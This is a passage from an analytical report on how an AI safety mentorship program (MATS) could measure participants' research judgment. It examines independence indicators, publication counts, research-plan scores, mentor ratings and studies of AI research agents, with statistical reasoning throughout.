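| Mentor's centrality (C) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Mentor's clustering (K) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Papers without the mentor (P) | 6 of 8 = 0.75 | 1 of 8 = 0.125 |
| Topics without the mentor (T) | 2 of 4 = 0.50 | 1 of 4 = 0.25 |
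| Calculation | (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.75 + 1.00) / 4 | (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.125 + 0.50) / 4 |
| Score | 0.79 | 0.26 |

Lena's score is three times Omar's. Their scores would not change if she wrote her six papers without the mentor at a company where her manager assigned every question, while Omar chose the questions for all eight of his papers and his mentor mostly helped with the writing. Van den Besselaar and Sandström suggest repeating the calculation for every frequent co-author, which would reveal Lena's manager but not who made the decisions. No version of the score measures whether the questions were good.

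They tried the indicator on two pairs of scientists whom research managers had considered very promising. In each pair, one became a full professor and the other left for industry. The professors scored 0.89 and 0.76, and the two who left scored 0.33 and 0.13. Citation impact would have predicted the wrong outcomes, since it was higher for the scientist who left in both pairs. This is encouraging, but with four people, the professors would get the top two scores by chance one time in six. The test also treats a professorship as the successful outcome, whereas alignment programs are often pleased when alumni join a company.

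One of the four scientists shows why the combination is better than the simple rule about supervisors. This scientist wrote 25% of his or her papers without either supervisor, which could satisfy the European Research Council's test, but all of those papers were on topics the supervisors had entered years earlier.

MATS could calculate the score more easily than most institutions because it already knows who its mentors are. A follow-up paper, *What is researcher independence and how can it be measured?* (2022), found that large-scale calculation is feasible and that the main difficulty is identifying supervisors. The bigger obstacle for MATS is that its alumni have published so little. Someone whose only paper is with the mentor has P = 0 and T = 0. One more paper, without the mentor and on a new topic, raises both to 0.5 and adds 0.375 to the score before the network measures change, which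 is too much for a single paper to change any measure of a person.

### Does leaving an advisor lead to success?

If researchers who separate from their advisors go on to do better work, separation might at least be a useful early sign of judgment. In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) studied 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Protégés did better when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Protégés who wrote all their papers with their mentor had about 78% lower odds of winning a scientific prize than those who wrote none with them (a drop of 1.5 in log odds). For example, odds of 1 to 10 would fall to about 1 to 45.

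They compared mentors who later won prizes with mentors who had matching records on 11 attributes but never won, assuming that similar mentors attract similar students. This makes it more plausible that a good mentor helps, but it does not make the students who left comparable with those who stayed. Capable students may find it easier to attract their own money and collaborators, in which case talent would explain both why they left and why they won a prize.

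*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. Citation impact followed an inverted U and was highest among mentees who moved a moderate distance from their mentor's topics. Writing many papers with the mentor was associated with lower impact when it happened after the first five years in chemistry and neuroscience, or during the first five years in physics. But mentees who shared more collaborators with their mentor had higher impact, so the results do not favor cutting ties with the mentor entirely.

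The scientists in this study had all published at least 20 papers, and the regressions covered only careers of at least 30 years. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count people who attempted early independence and then left academia. Suppose 100 researchers separate early from their mentors and 100 stay close. Thirty of the first group become very successful and the other 70 leave academia, while 60 of the second group have respectable careers. A study of the survivors would find that early separation is associated with success, even though it ended most of the careers in that group. Xing and colleagues also note that citations do not capture independent thinking and research design, which are close to what a study of judgment would need to measure.

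Other studies give mixed results. *The impact of research independence on PhD students' careers*, by Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin, compared French science and engineering students' theses with their supervisors' research. A later version, *Research independence* (2024), links independence to more articles and a higher chance of an academic career, but fewer citations. In biomedicine, *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, by Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), found that trainees whose work resembled their graduate mentor's went on to train more researchers.

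There are good reasons to expect mixed results. HKU Business School's *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance* suggests that advisees whose work overlaps with their advisor's may pick up the advisor's unwritten knowledge and benefit from the advisor's status, but may also seem to lack independence and have to compete with the advisor. Only the unwritten knowledge has much to do with how well an advisee makes decisions. Leaving a mentor's topic is therefore some evidence that a MATS alumnus is independent, but very little evidence that they have good judgment.

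### What AI research agents change

A finished machine-learning paper used to be good evidence that at least one of its authors could write the code and run the experiments. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks with little supervision, have made it weaker evidence.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data have shifted from what it can handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to rented processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference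 submission.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. People had to fix one software bug, and also extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Many of the failures were poor decisions about what to try next, what a result meant and when to stop. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but committed to one method after five hours. The other agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could help, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap". The agents also used a tool to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing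 their claims, without rethinking the data or methods.

This is unusually clear evidence that good execution can exist without adequate judgment, but the study is small. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures. But they disagree about whether the cause was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get locked into an early conclusion. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, so coming up with sensible ideas was not the main problem. People had already chosen the questions, so the study did not test the agents' ability to choose them.

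If an agent did most of the engineering for an alumni paper, the paper is weaker evidence that its human authors can execute. But if agents still make poor research decisions, a really good paper is stronger evidence that somebody on the team made good ones, though that person could be the mentor.

Distinguishing good papers from accepted ones also becomes more important. Kirgis and colleagues describe an AI-written paper that passed review at a 2025 ICLR conference workshop, and another that the AI system's developer said was accepted at ACL, a major language-processing conference, after humans helped prepare the manuscript. Reviewing is also very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

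This noise is easier to exploit when papers take little effort to produce. If every submission has a 20% chance of acceptance, someone who produces two papers in a year has a 36% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.8²). Someone who uses agents to produce ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰), without making any better decisions. So if MATS cohorts from 2026 onward publish more than earlier ones, better tools may be the cause.

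Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models on a larger set of papers. If agents learn to make good research decisions too, even an excellent paper will be weak evidence about the judgment of the people who wrote it.

### The case for counting papers

Papers have several advantages over surveys. Anyone can read them, and reviewers outside the program have examined many of them. Alumni who ignore a questionnaire still leave a publication record. Most importantly, an analyst can also count papers by rejected applicants, who have no mentor to rate them and no reason to answer a survey. A program could start with these counts if it wanted to know whether it increases the amount of finished research.

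Papers are only partly external evidence. Reviewers are independent of the program, but they see a project after the mentor has corrected it, so a high acceptance rate may reflect how good the mentors are.

Papers are hard to fake, but a genuine paper can still show poor judgment. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents hid or misrepresented data. The experiments were real, and a single script could reproduce all the results. The papers failed because the agents answered the question badly. Likewise, a count of alumni papers is good evidence that people did the work, but it doesn't show whether they chose their projects well.

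A record of who proposed the question and who decided which ideas to drop would make papers more informative. MATS could ask the participant and the mentor separately for this information when they submit a paper.

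## Do participants' project proposals show judgment?

A project proposal records some of the decisions that a finished paper doesn't show. The participant has to name a question, explain why it deserves months of work and choose the first experiments. Choosing and justifying a question is a large part of research judgment, so proposals seem to be the most direct evidence of judgment that programs routinely collect. Participants also write them before knowing the results, so luck can't affect how good the choices look.

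In the sycophancy example, a plan could have shown the choice of topic, of model and questions, and of a simple or elaborate probe. A far-sighted participant might also have listed the control that later exposed the probe's weakness. The other four decisions were made in response to results, so an ordinary plan could not have included them.

Even the early decisions may not be the participant's own, since a mentor may have supplied the question. A fluent writer or a language model can also make a weak idea read like a strong one. Reviewers can judge only whether the idea sounds plausible, because nobody has tried it yet.

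### The MATS research plan

In winter 2023–24, MATS required its 63 participants to write a research plan halfway through the ten-week program. They described a way AI could cause serious harm, explained how research might reduce that risk (a "theory of change") and proposed a project. Ten MATS alumni graded the plans.

| Part of the plan | Points available | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model or risk factor | 20 | 15 |
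| Theory of change | 40 | 32 |
| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | 32 |
| Whole plan | 100 | 76 |

The medians of the parts don't have to add up to the overall median. MATS concluded from these scores that most participants can "effectively formulate and present a research plan". That may well be true, but MATS gives no scores to compare the 76 with, whether for plans that participants wrote on arrival or for plans by rejected applicants or established researchers.

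The rubric also awards 60 of the 100 points for the argument that the work matters. Making that argument is part of choosing a problem well, but a good argument can make up for poor research design. Suppose one participant scores 18, 36 and 22 on the three parts and another scores 12, 26 and 38. Both get 76. The first wrote a persuasive account of AI risk but proposed a mediocre project, while the second planned excellent experiments but didn't fully explain their purpose.

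Participants had help with their plans. Mentors most often "shaped" a participant's project, and some assigned the topic or offered a list of topics. The research managers ran a workshop and office hours on the assignment. One mentor reported that the research manager had helped the participant write various reports because the manager knew what structure MATS expected. This help is useful teaching, but it means a plan's score partly reflects the mentor's judgment and the manager's experience.

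MATS considered the plan grades, along with mentors' endorsements and independent funding, when it decided whom to admit to the extension. Fifty people applied. MATS had accepted 72% of them when it published its figures, and another 4% were waiting for a decision. It valued outside funding because funders assess the research themselves.

The three criteria overlap, however. The endorsement came from a mentor who had often shaped the plan, and many participants reused parts of the plan when they applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports AI safety research. The fund approved extension funding for 30 of the 42 participants who applied for it. These decisions came from outside MATS, but MATS had designed the assignment around the fund's application, and one of the fund's grantmakers had given participants a workshop on how the fund makes decisions.

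The assignment does seem to have taught people to write grant proposals, or at least to feel able to. At the start of the program, 69% of participants felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting one, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident. But a participant could make all of this progress while working on a question the mentor chose.

### Plan scores and later results

If the plans reveal judgment, people who write better ones should tend to do better research. One part of the May 2026 MATS analysis, *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, tests this in three cohorts (SRP and FRP are MATS's abbreviations for the research plan). It compares each person's plan score with a combined mentor rating and with their record in the tracker of alumni publications. Because the rubric changed between cohorts, the analysis correlates people's ranks within each cohort rather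 than their raw scores.

| Cohort | People with a mentor rating | Correlation with mentor rating | Approximate 95% interval | Correlation with having published | Correlation with number of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 72 | +0.23 | 0.00 to 0.44 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| 8.0 | 98 | +0.11 | −0.09 to 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| 9.0 | 86 | +0.06 | −0.15 to 0.27 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

The analysis does not give the intervals, but they can be approximated from the correlations and sample sizes with Fisher's transformation, a standard method. For cohort 7.0, the correlation of 0.23 becomes 0.234 on the transformed scale, with a margin of error of 1.96/√(72 − 3), or 0.236. The resulting interval, −0.002 to 0.470, converts back to correlations from 0.00 to 0.44. The true intervals may be somewhat wider because the data contain rows for teams, and if teammates shared a plan, there were fewer separate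 plans than people.

The data don't establish that the correlation with mentor ratings fell across cohorts, though the writer describes it as decreasing and points out that scores from the most ambitious rubric, in 9.0, agreed least with the mentors' ratings. So they don't show that the new rubric made the scores worse. The three intervals overlap heavily. If the true correlation were the same in 7.0 and 9.0, the correlations in samples of this size would still differ by 0.17 or more almost 30% of the time. If it were the same in all three cohorts and the estimates were equally uncertain, they would have a one-in-six chance of falling steadily from the first cohort to the last.

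If all three cohorts share one true correlation between plan scores and mentor ratings, the best estimate is about 0.13, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.25. At 0.13, about 54% of the people in the top half on plan scores would also be in the top half on mentor ratings, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. MATS would learn very little from a participant's plan score about how a mentor would rate them.

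Plan scores were even less related to publications. The largest of the six correlations is 0.08, two are negative, and all six are compatible with zero, although the analysis describes them as "modest but generally positive". The results for Cohort 9.0 are inconclusive because few of its members had published anything yet. The lack of a clear correlation in the earlier cohorts is still a little surprising. If MATS continued to use plan grades in admissions to the extension, people with high grades would have had more time and support to finish a paper, which should have produced a positive correlation even if the grades were unrelated to ability.

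### Why the scores predict so little

The plan scores may reflect a quality that mentors don't rate. The writer suggests that reducing AI risk, which the newest rubric emphasizes, is a different quality from executing research. Someone can reason well about which risks matter and still be slow to get an experiment working. The analysis reports only the total plan score, but MATS could test this explanation by correlating the score for each part with the mentor rating. If the explanation is right, the score for planned activities should correlate more strongly with the rating than the score for the theory of change does.

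Another explanation is noise, from either small samples or unreliable scoring. Small samples, which the analysis mentions, make a correlation uncertain but don't push it in a particular direction. Unreliable scoring pushes it towards zero, and adding participants would not fix that. MATS's published results do not include a measure of how closely the plans' graders agreed, but research funders have studied the same problem on a much larger scale.

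In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. The correlation averaged between 0.50 and 0.65 at the four funders, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly regard as good. Earlier studies they cite found much lower reliability for a single reviewer, from 0.17 to 0.37.

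Averaging several reviewers' scores makes them more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k reviewers as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one reviewer. One Norwegian funder had an r of 0.29 even after trying to improve agreement. At that level, two reviewers would give 0.45 and eight would give 0.77. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that reaching 0.75 would take between 6 and 15 reviewers per application, depending on which of the earlier figures is right.

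If each MATS plan had one grader with a reliability of 0.29, and the mentor ratings had a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation between grades and ratings would be only 0.38 (√(0.29 × 0.5)), even if plan quality and research ability were perfectly correlated. Under the same assumptions, a true correlation of 0.34 would appear as 0.13, the estimate for the three cohorts combined. The weak correlations are therefore compatible with plans that contain a fair amount of information about research ability and graders who extract little of it.

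A program can't solve this by adjusting scores for harsh and lenient graders, because stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement in the Norwegian data. Much more of it came from reasonable differences of opinion about particular applications. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to bring only small improvements.

Reviewers may also agree least about proposals with weaknesses, where a program most needs agreement. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) asked 605 experienced reviewers to score written summaries of proposals. When the summary described an outstanding proposal without weaknesses, 55% of reviewers chose the most common overall score. When both the approach and the investigator looked risky, 29% did. Most plans by newcomers to a field will have some weaknesses,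 and reviewers have to decide how much each one matters.

Finally, the mentor ratings may be at fault. The May 2026 analysis calls them "the cleaner instrument", but a low correlation between two measures can't show which one is better. The mentor ratings also have a known problem. According to *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of their variation. If bad mentor ratings were the whole explanation, however, plan scores might still have predicted publications. Plan scores predicted neither mentor ratings nor publications, which suggests that they are at least part of the problem. This evidence is slight, because publications are also a poor measure of judgment.

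### From a rated idea to a finished study

More reliable scores would solve only part of the problem, because reviewers can agree that an idea is promising and all be wrong. Checking their judgment requires carrying out the ideas, including ones they disliked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* with 43 ideas for research on language models. Human experts had written 19, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Expert reviewers had already scored all of them as written proposals.

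Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. The researchers had three months to carry out the idea and write a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. A new group of 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed each idea. Four or five experts scored each project. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

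| | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After people carried out both sets of ideas, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ones on all four, but there were so few projects that these differences could be due to chance. The drop in score from proposal to finished project was significantly larger for the AI ideas on every measure.

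For the human ideas, reviewers' expectations were about right on average for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. But the reviewers were poor at predicting which ideas would turn out well. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. This matters for a program that grades its participants' plans, because the scores need to rank individuals correctly.

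The samples are too small to conclude that proposal scores are useless. By the same approximation as before, the interval for human ideas is −0.32 to 0.57. Combining the two groups gives a correlation of 0.02, with an interval of −0.30 to 0.33. Noise in both sets of reviews would also have weakened the correlations. A strong relationship between the scores is unlikely given these results, but a moderate one is still possible.

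The reviewers' comments help explain the gap. When reviewers had only a proposal, they often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a prompting idea was "pretty hard to predict" but would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded. When reviewers also had the results, they noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures, high computing costs and methods that barely beat a simple alternative.

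Some proposals also called for work that was impractical or impossible. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. Another included a study in which native speakers of several languages would rate the model's answers, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Six of the AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but Si and colleagues found the same gap when they left those six out.

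The design helps measure judgment because the person who proposed an idea did not carry it out, so a brilliant programmer could not rescue their own bad idea. But the ban on changing the core method excluded much of what good researchers do when an idea starts to fail. A MATS participant with good judgment might write a mediocre plan, notice the problem in the second week and switch to something better. The ideas were also all about new ways of prompting language models, so the result may not apply to research that requires training a model or developing a theory.

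Grant scores seem to have some predictive value at the extremes. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, in which a score one standard deviation worse than the average for funded grants was associated with 15% fewer citations. A reanalysis found that this predictive power was limited to the best 2% of scores. Among all grants in the best 20%, the scores had an AUC of 0.54 for predicting success, barely better than chance. MATS admits a small share of its applicants, so the differences between its participants' plans may also be too small for reviewers to rank them.

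### Plans written with AI

The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, and expert reviewers still preferred them on paper to human experts' ideas. A participant who asked a current model for a research question could therefore submit a plan that scores higher than one based on their own question. Newer models may produce better ideas, or they may only be better at making ideas sound good, and we can't tell which from a plan's score.

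This has already happened in another written exercise, the research-taste test that MATS gave some applicants in 2026. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that people whom the graders marked as having cheated with AI scored high. The mentors' streams did not rank them, so the evidence of misuse seems to have mattered more than the score. But graders have to notice misuse first, and it is harder to define in a research plan because researchers now use AI in their ordinary work, and choosing which of a model's suggestions to pursue itself takes good judgment. Reviewers could assess that choice if participants also submitted the suggestions they rejected and their reasons.

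### Making proposals better evidence

The easiest improvement would be to keep the draft that a participant writes before the mentor comments on it. Reviewers could then score both that draft and the final version to see how much the mentor contributed. Participants could also state in their plans which early result would make them abandon the project. A few months later, MATS could check whether they kept to this or had a good reason not to.

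Measuring improvement would require each participant to write one proposal on arrival and another at the end, both without a mentor. Participants will know much more about their field by the end, so a better second proposal could reflect ten weeks of reading rather than better judgment. Assigning two unfamiliar topics would reduce this problem. Half the participants could start with one topic and half with the other, so that a difference in difficulty wouldn't look like progress. Everyone would need the same AI tools on both occasions, or a new model released during the program could produce the improvement.

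Reviewers should score proposals before they talk to one another, and without knowing who wrote each one or when. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers of grant applications was 0.08 before discussion, and discussion raised agreement within panels to 0.67. But agreement between different panels after discussion was −0.05, so one panel's consensus did not predict another's.

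MATS needs several reviewers per proposal to compare individuals, for example to decide who joins the extension. A program needs fewer to measure its participants' average improvement, because errors in individual scores largely cancel out. If 90 participants each wrote two proposals, and the changes in their scores had a standard deviation of 14 points, the average change would have a margin of error of about 3 points. An average improvement of 5 points would clearly exceed that margin, but the program would still need a comparison group to show that it caused the improvement.

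Someone should also carry out some of the proposals, chosen at random or from the whole range of scores, because choosing only the best would introduce range restriction. At the rates that Si and colleagues paid ($20 an hour, a $600 bonus and $50 per review), one project would cost about $2,900 before computing costs, and 40 would cost about $115,000. AI agents could do the work for less if they were reliable enough, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 made poor decisions, which could make a good proposal fail.

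## What do mentors' ratings capture?

Mentors see decisions that papers and proposals leave out. In the sycophancy example, the mentor knows that the participant was ready to write up the 94% result, and that the same participant designed the control that showed it was misleading. Asking mentors is the obvious way for a program to find out how well its participants make decisions.

Mentors see only part of a participant's work, though. Participants in the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them. One participant's mentor knew the project only at a high level. Another mentor and participant worked remotely and, in the last few weeks, met once a week for 20 to 30 minutes. Mentors with this little contact can judge a project's broad direction but will miss most of the small choices about what to try next.

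Participants may also hide their worst decisions. MATS acknowledges that mentors' evaluations affect who progresses in the program, and possibly who gets outside grants, so participants can be reluctant to reveal problems. Someone stuck for three weeks may tell the mentor only about the idea that finally worked.

Mentors have reasons to rate generously. They chose the participant, so a low rating is partly an admission that they chose badly. They often shaped the topic and may be co-authors of the paper. One summer 2023 participant said the mentor's research taste had kept them from working on "far less promising stuff". If that mentor rated the participant's choice of direction, the mentor was partly grading their own advice. Mentors also have some reason to be strict, because a mentor who recommends a weak participant for the extension may have to supervise that person for several more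 months.

### What MATS asked its mentors

MATS asked its summer 2023 mentors to rate, out of 10, how enthusiastic they were about participants' research continuing, and its headline result was that 94% of the ratings were 7 or higher. A 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if the research stopped, and a 5 meant the mentor was on the fence. Some readers objected that people often treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores. MATS then explained that 28% of the ratings were 9 and 18% were 10, so 48% were 7 or 8. One mentor replied that they had given 7s and 8s to people they were excited about and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. Two mentors who both gave an 8 could therefore have differed a lot in how enthusiastic they were.

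The question was also about the project rather than the participant. A mentor might want a project to continue because it advances the mentor's own agenda, even if the participant made few of the decisions. The winter survey asked instead whether the participant should receive support to continue AI safety research, and the average rating was 8.1 both times.

Mentors had also rated research taste in the summer, but MATS left those results out of its original report to keep it short. MATS added them after the readers' comments and included taste ratings in its winter report too. The table shows the averages MATS published for each program, and which qualities the May 2026 analysis combined into one rating for later cohorts.

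| Quality | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 | Part of the combined rating for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | 7.0 | 7.4 | Yes, as "domain skill" |
| Knowledge of the field | 6.7 | 6.9 | Yes, as "AI safety knowledge" |
| Motivation | 8.9 | Not reported | Yes, as "mission alignment" |
| Research taste | 7.1 | 7.2 | No |
| Theory of change | Not reported | 7.0 | No |
| Research execution | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |

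Taste is the only quality with published ratings from both early programs that is missing from the later combined rating. MATS may have kept asking mentors about it, but the analysis contains no such scores. This is unfortunate because the taste question came close to defining independent research judgment. Mentors rated how well participants could "independently iterate on research direction", for example by noticing their own confusion and changing course when a direction was unproductive.

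The taste ratings are still hard to interpret. On the summer scale, a 7 meant someone who can "typically identify and pursue fruitful research directions independently", so the average participant, at 7.1, had just reached that standard. In winter, the same description was given for an 8. If mentors saw the same scale as participants, the average winter participant, at 7.2, fell short of that standard. The two cohorts may have differed in ability, but it seems at least as likely that many mentors give a 7 to someone they consider good, regardless of the description next to the number.

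The winter mentors rated participants only once, halfway through the program, so their ratings can't show whether anyone's taste improved. MATS's evidence of improvement came from the participants, who rated their own taste 1.35 points higher on average at the end than at the start. Mentors didn't evaluate seven of the 63 participants. In the summer, some mentors didn't respond, and MATS warned that mentors had different standards and priorities.

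In the winter survey, mentors also made predictions that MATS could later check. They named career outcomes they thought each participant could probably achieve within a year if the participant wanted to. Of the 56 participants they evaluated, they thought 43 (77%) could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and nine could found a new research organization.

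These predictions look optimistic compared with the publication tracker in *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. About two years later, roughly 65% of the 51 people listed under that cohort or its extension had published a paper. But "could if they wanted to" is easier to meet than "will", and some alumni may have taken jobs that rarely lead to papers. A better check would compare each prediction with that person's record, because mentors may have been too optimistic overall but right about who was most likely to succeed.

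### One impression or four qualities?

The combined rating averages four scores, none of which is for research judgment or independence. Mentors who admire a participant's decisions can only reflect that in one of these four scores, most likely research execution. Whether they do depends partly on how carefully they separate the four qualities.

*Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (May 2026) addresses this question using principal component analysis. The method first puts the four scores on a common scale. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across participants. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. Four scores produce four components, which together account for all the variation.

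If the four scores were unrelated, each component would account for about 25% of the variation, give or take some chance differences. If every mentor gave a participant the same number for all four qualities, the first component would account for 100%. The results were in between:

| Cohort | People | First component | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 62% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
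| 7.0 | 76 | 60% | 23% | 9% | 7% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 66% | 22% | 7% | 5% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 69% | 21% | 6% | 4% |

The weights in the first component, called loadings, were between 0.44 and 0.53. The squares of the four loadings add up to 1, so equal loadings would each be 0.50. The first component is therefore almost the same as the simple average of the four scores. The share of the variation it accounts for also indicates how closely the scores are related. If every pair of scores has the same correlation r, that share is (1 + 3r)/4. A share of 60% implies a correlation of about 0.47, and 69% implies about 0.59.

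The writer concludes that mentors mostly rate a single "overall quality" and advises readers not to interpret the second component. That component's share is about 10–15% in the written summary but 21–23% in the table, which is harder to dismiss. If the ratings consisted of one general impression plus unrelated noise, the second, third and fourth components should be about the same size. In cohort 8.0 that would be 11% each, but they were 22%, 7% and 5%. Small samples produce some imbalance by chance, but the second component was at least about twice as large as the third in every cohort.

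The scores may therefore fall into two pairs. Correlations of 0.76 within each pair and 0.44 between the pairs would exactly reproduce the first two components' shares of the variance in cohort 8.0, with 6% for each of the other two. Domain skill could naturally pair with research execution, and AI safety knowledge with mission alignment. This is a guess, because the writer reports no loadings for the second component. But it suggests mentors make at least one distinction, perhaps between how well someone does research and how well they fit the field.

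### Why the scores rise and fall together

The writer attributes the pattern to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person affects their score on every quality. A mentor who is impressed by a participant's code might assume that the participant also knows the literature. This is plausible, but the same correlations would appear if the qualities really occurred together. Someone who has worked on alignment for three years will probably have better technical skills, more knowledge of the field and a stronger commitment to it than someone who arrived last month.

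Differences in mentors' generosity could also produce the pattern. Suppose each score is the sum of the mentor's generosity and their opinion of one quality, the four opinions are unrelated, and generosity varies as much as each opinion does. Any two scores will then correlate at 0.5, and the first component will account for 62.5% of the variation. That is within the range MATS found, even though the overall rating in this example mostly reflects the mentor's generosity.

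To check for this, an analyst could subtract each mentor's average from that mentor's ratings. But MATS places about 120 participants with about 100 mentors in a cohort, so many mentors rate too few people for a meaningful average. Subtracting the averages would also remove real differences between participants if some mentors attract stronger ones.

Having two people rate each participant independently would help more. Suppose the two raters' scores for technical skill correlate at 0.5. If one rater's scores for technical skill also correlate at 0.45 with the other rater's scores for safety knowledge, the two qualities probably do go together. If that correlation is only 0.1, but each rater's own scores for the two qualities correlate at 0.6, a halo effect or generosity better explains the 0.6.

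MATS already has some data for this comparison, because some participants received more than one evaluation, but the writer averaged those evaluations instead of comparing them. Two mentors on the same project may have discussed the participant and formed a shared impression. A research manager would be a useful second rater, since research managers meet most participants weekly and did not choose them for their own project. But 40% of the mentors who worked with a research manager in winter 2023–24 thought the manager could have more research experience, so some managers may not be able to recognize a good research decision.

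Mentors could also be asked to rate specific behavior. A mentor can easily rely on a general impression to say whether a participant is strong at research, but less easily to say whether the participant noticed, without prompting, that a result had another explanation. MATS's old taste scale partly described specific behavior. For example, a 5 was for someone who can tell when they are stuck but not necessarily find a better direction. The top score, for someone who "could be a research team lead", still depended on a general impression.

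Mentors' ratings probably partly reflect judgment, because a mentor is likely to think better of someone who makes good decisions. They also reflect the mentor's generosity, the participant's technical skill and perhaps how pleasant the participant is to work with, in unknown proportions. *MATS fellow selection* reports that the ratings are only weakly related to research plan scores, coding tests and application data, but none of those measures judgment well enough to settle what the ratings capture.

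### What the averages can't show

The average combined rating was 7.20 in cohort 6.0, 7.34 in 7.0, 7.16 in 8.0 and 7.52 in 9.0. The writer calls these averages remarkably stable and sees no clear effect of MATS's changes to its admissions process. Cohort 9.0 stands out a little, with 40% of its members rated 8 or higher, compared with 22% to 33% in the other cohorts. Its average is higher than cohort 8.0's by about two and a half standard errors, estimating the spread from the quartiles. But the rating forms differed between cohorts, so the rise could reflect a better cohort, a different form or more generous mentors.

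A stable average rating doesn't show how much participants learned. If each participant is rated only once, a program that admits people who deserve a 7 and teaches them nothing could have the same average as one that admits people who deserve a 4 and raises them to 7. Mentors may also adjust their standards to the people they usually supervise, which would keep the average near 7 even if each cohort were much better than the last. Measuring growth requires rating each person at least twice against the same standard.

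### Do supervisors' opinions predict anything?

Research supervisors' opinions can be informative even when the rating is crude. Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), in *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*, studied 280 students who entered a PhD program at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. Three referees, typically former research supervisors, rated each applicant on a five-step scale from "Exceptional" to "Below Average".

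The 78 students with the best average ratings from mentors published a mean of 1.92 first-author papers during their PhD. The 62 students with an average rating of "Outstanding", one step below the top, published 1.15, and the 38 with weaker ratings published 1.13. Standardized test scores, undergraduate grades and months of research experience did not distinguish the more productive students from the less productive. Neither did ratings from faculty members who each interviewed the applicant for 30 minutes. Mentors may learn things by watching someone do research for months that interviewers cannot learn in a short conversation.

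The relationship was moderate. The gap between 1.92 and 1.15 papers is about half a standard deviation, so many students with weaker ratings published more than students with the best ones. Students who published nothing had slightly better ratings on average than students who published only as middle authors. The ratings also did not predict who finished the degree or how long it took. Hall and colleagues could study only admitted students, so range restriction may have hidden some of the value of tests and interviews.

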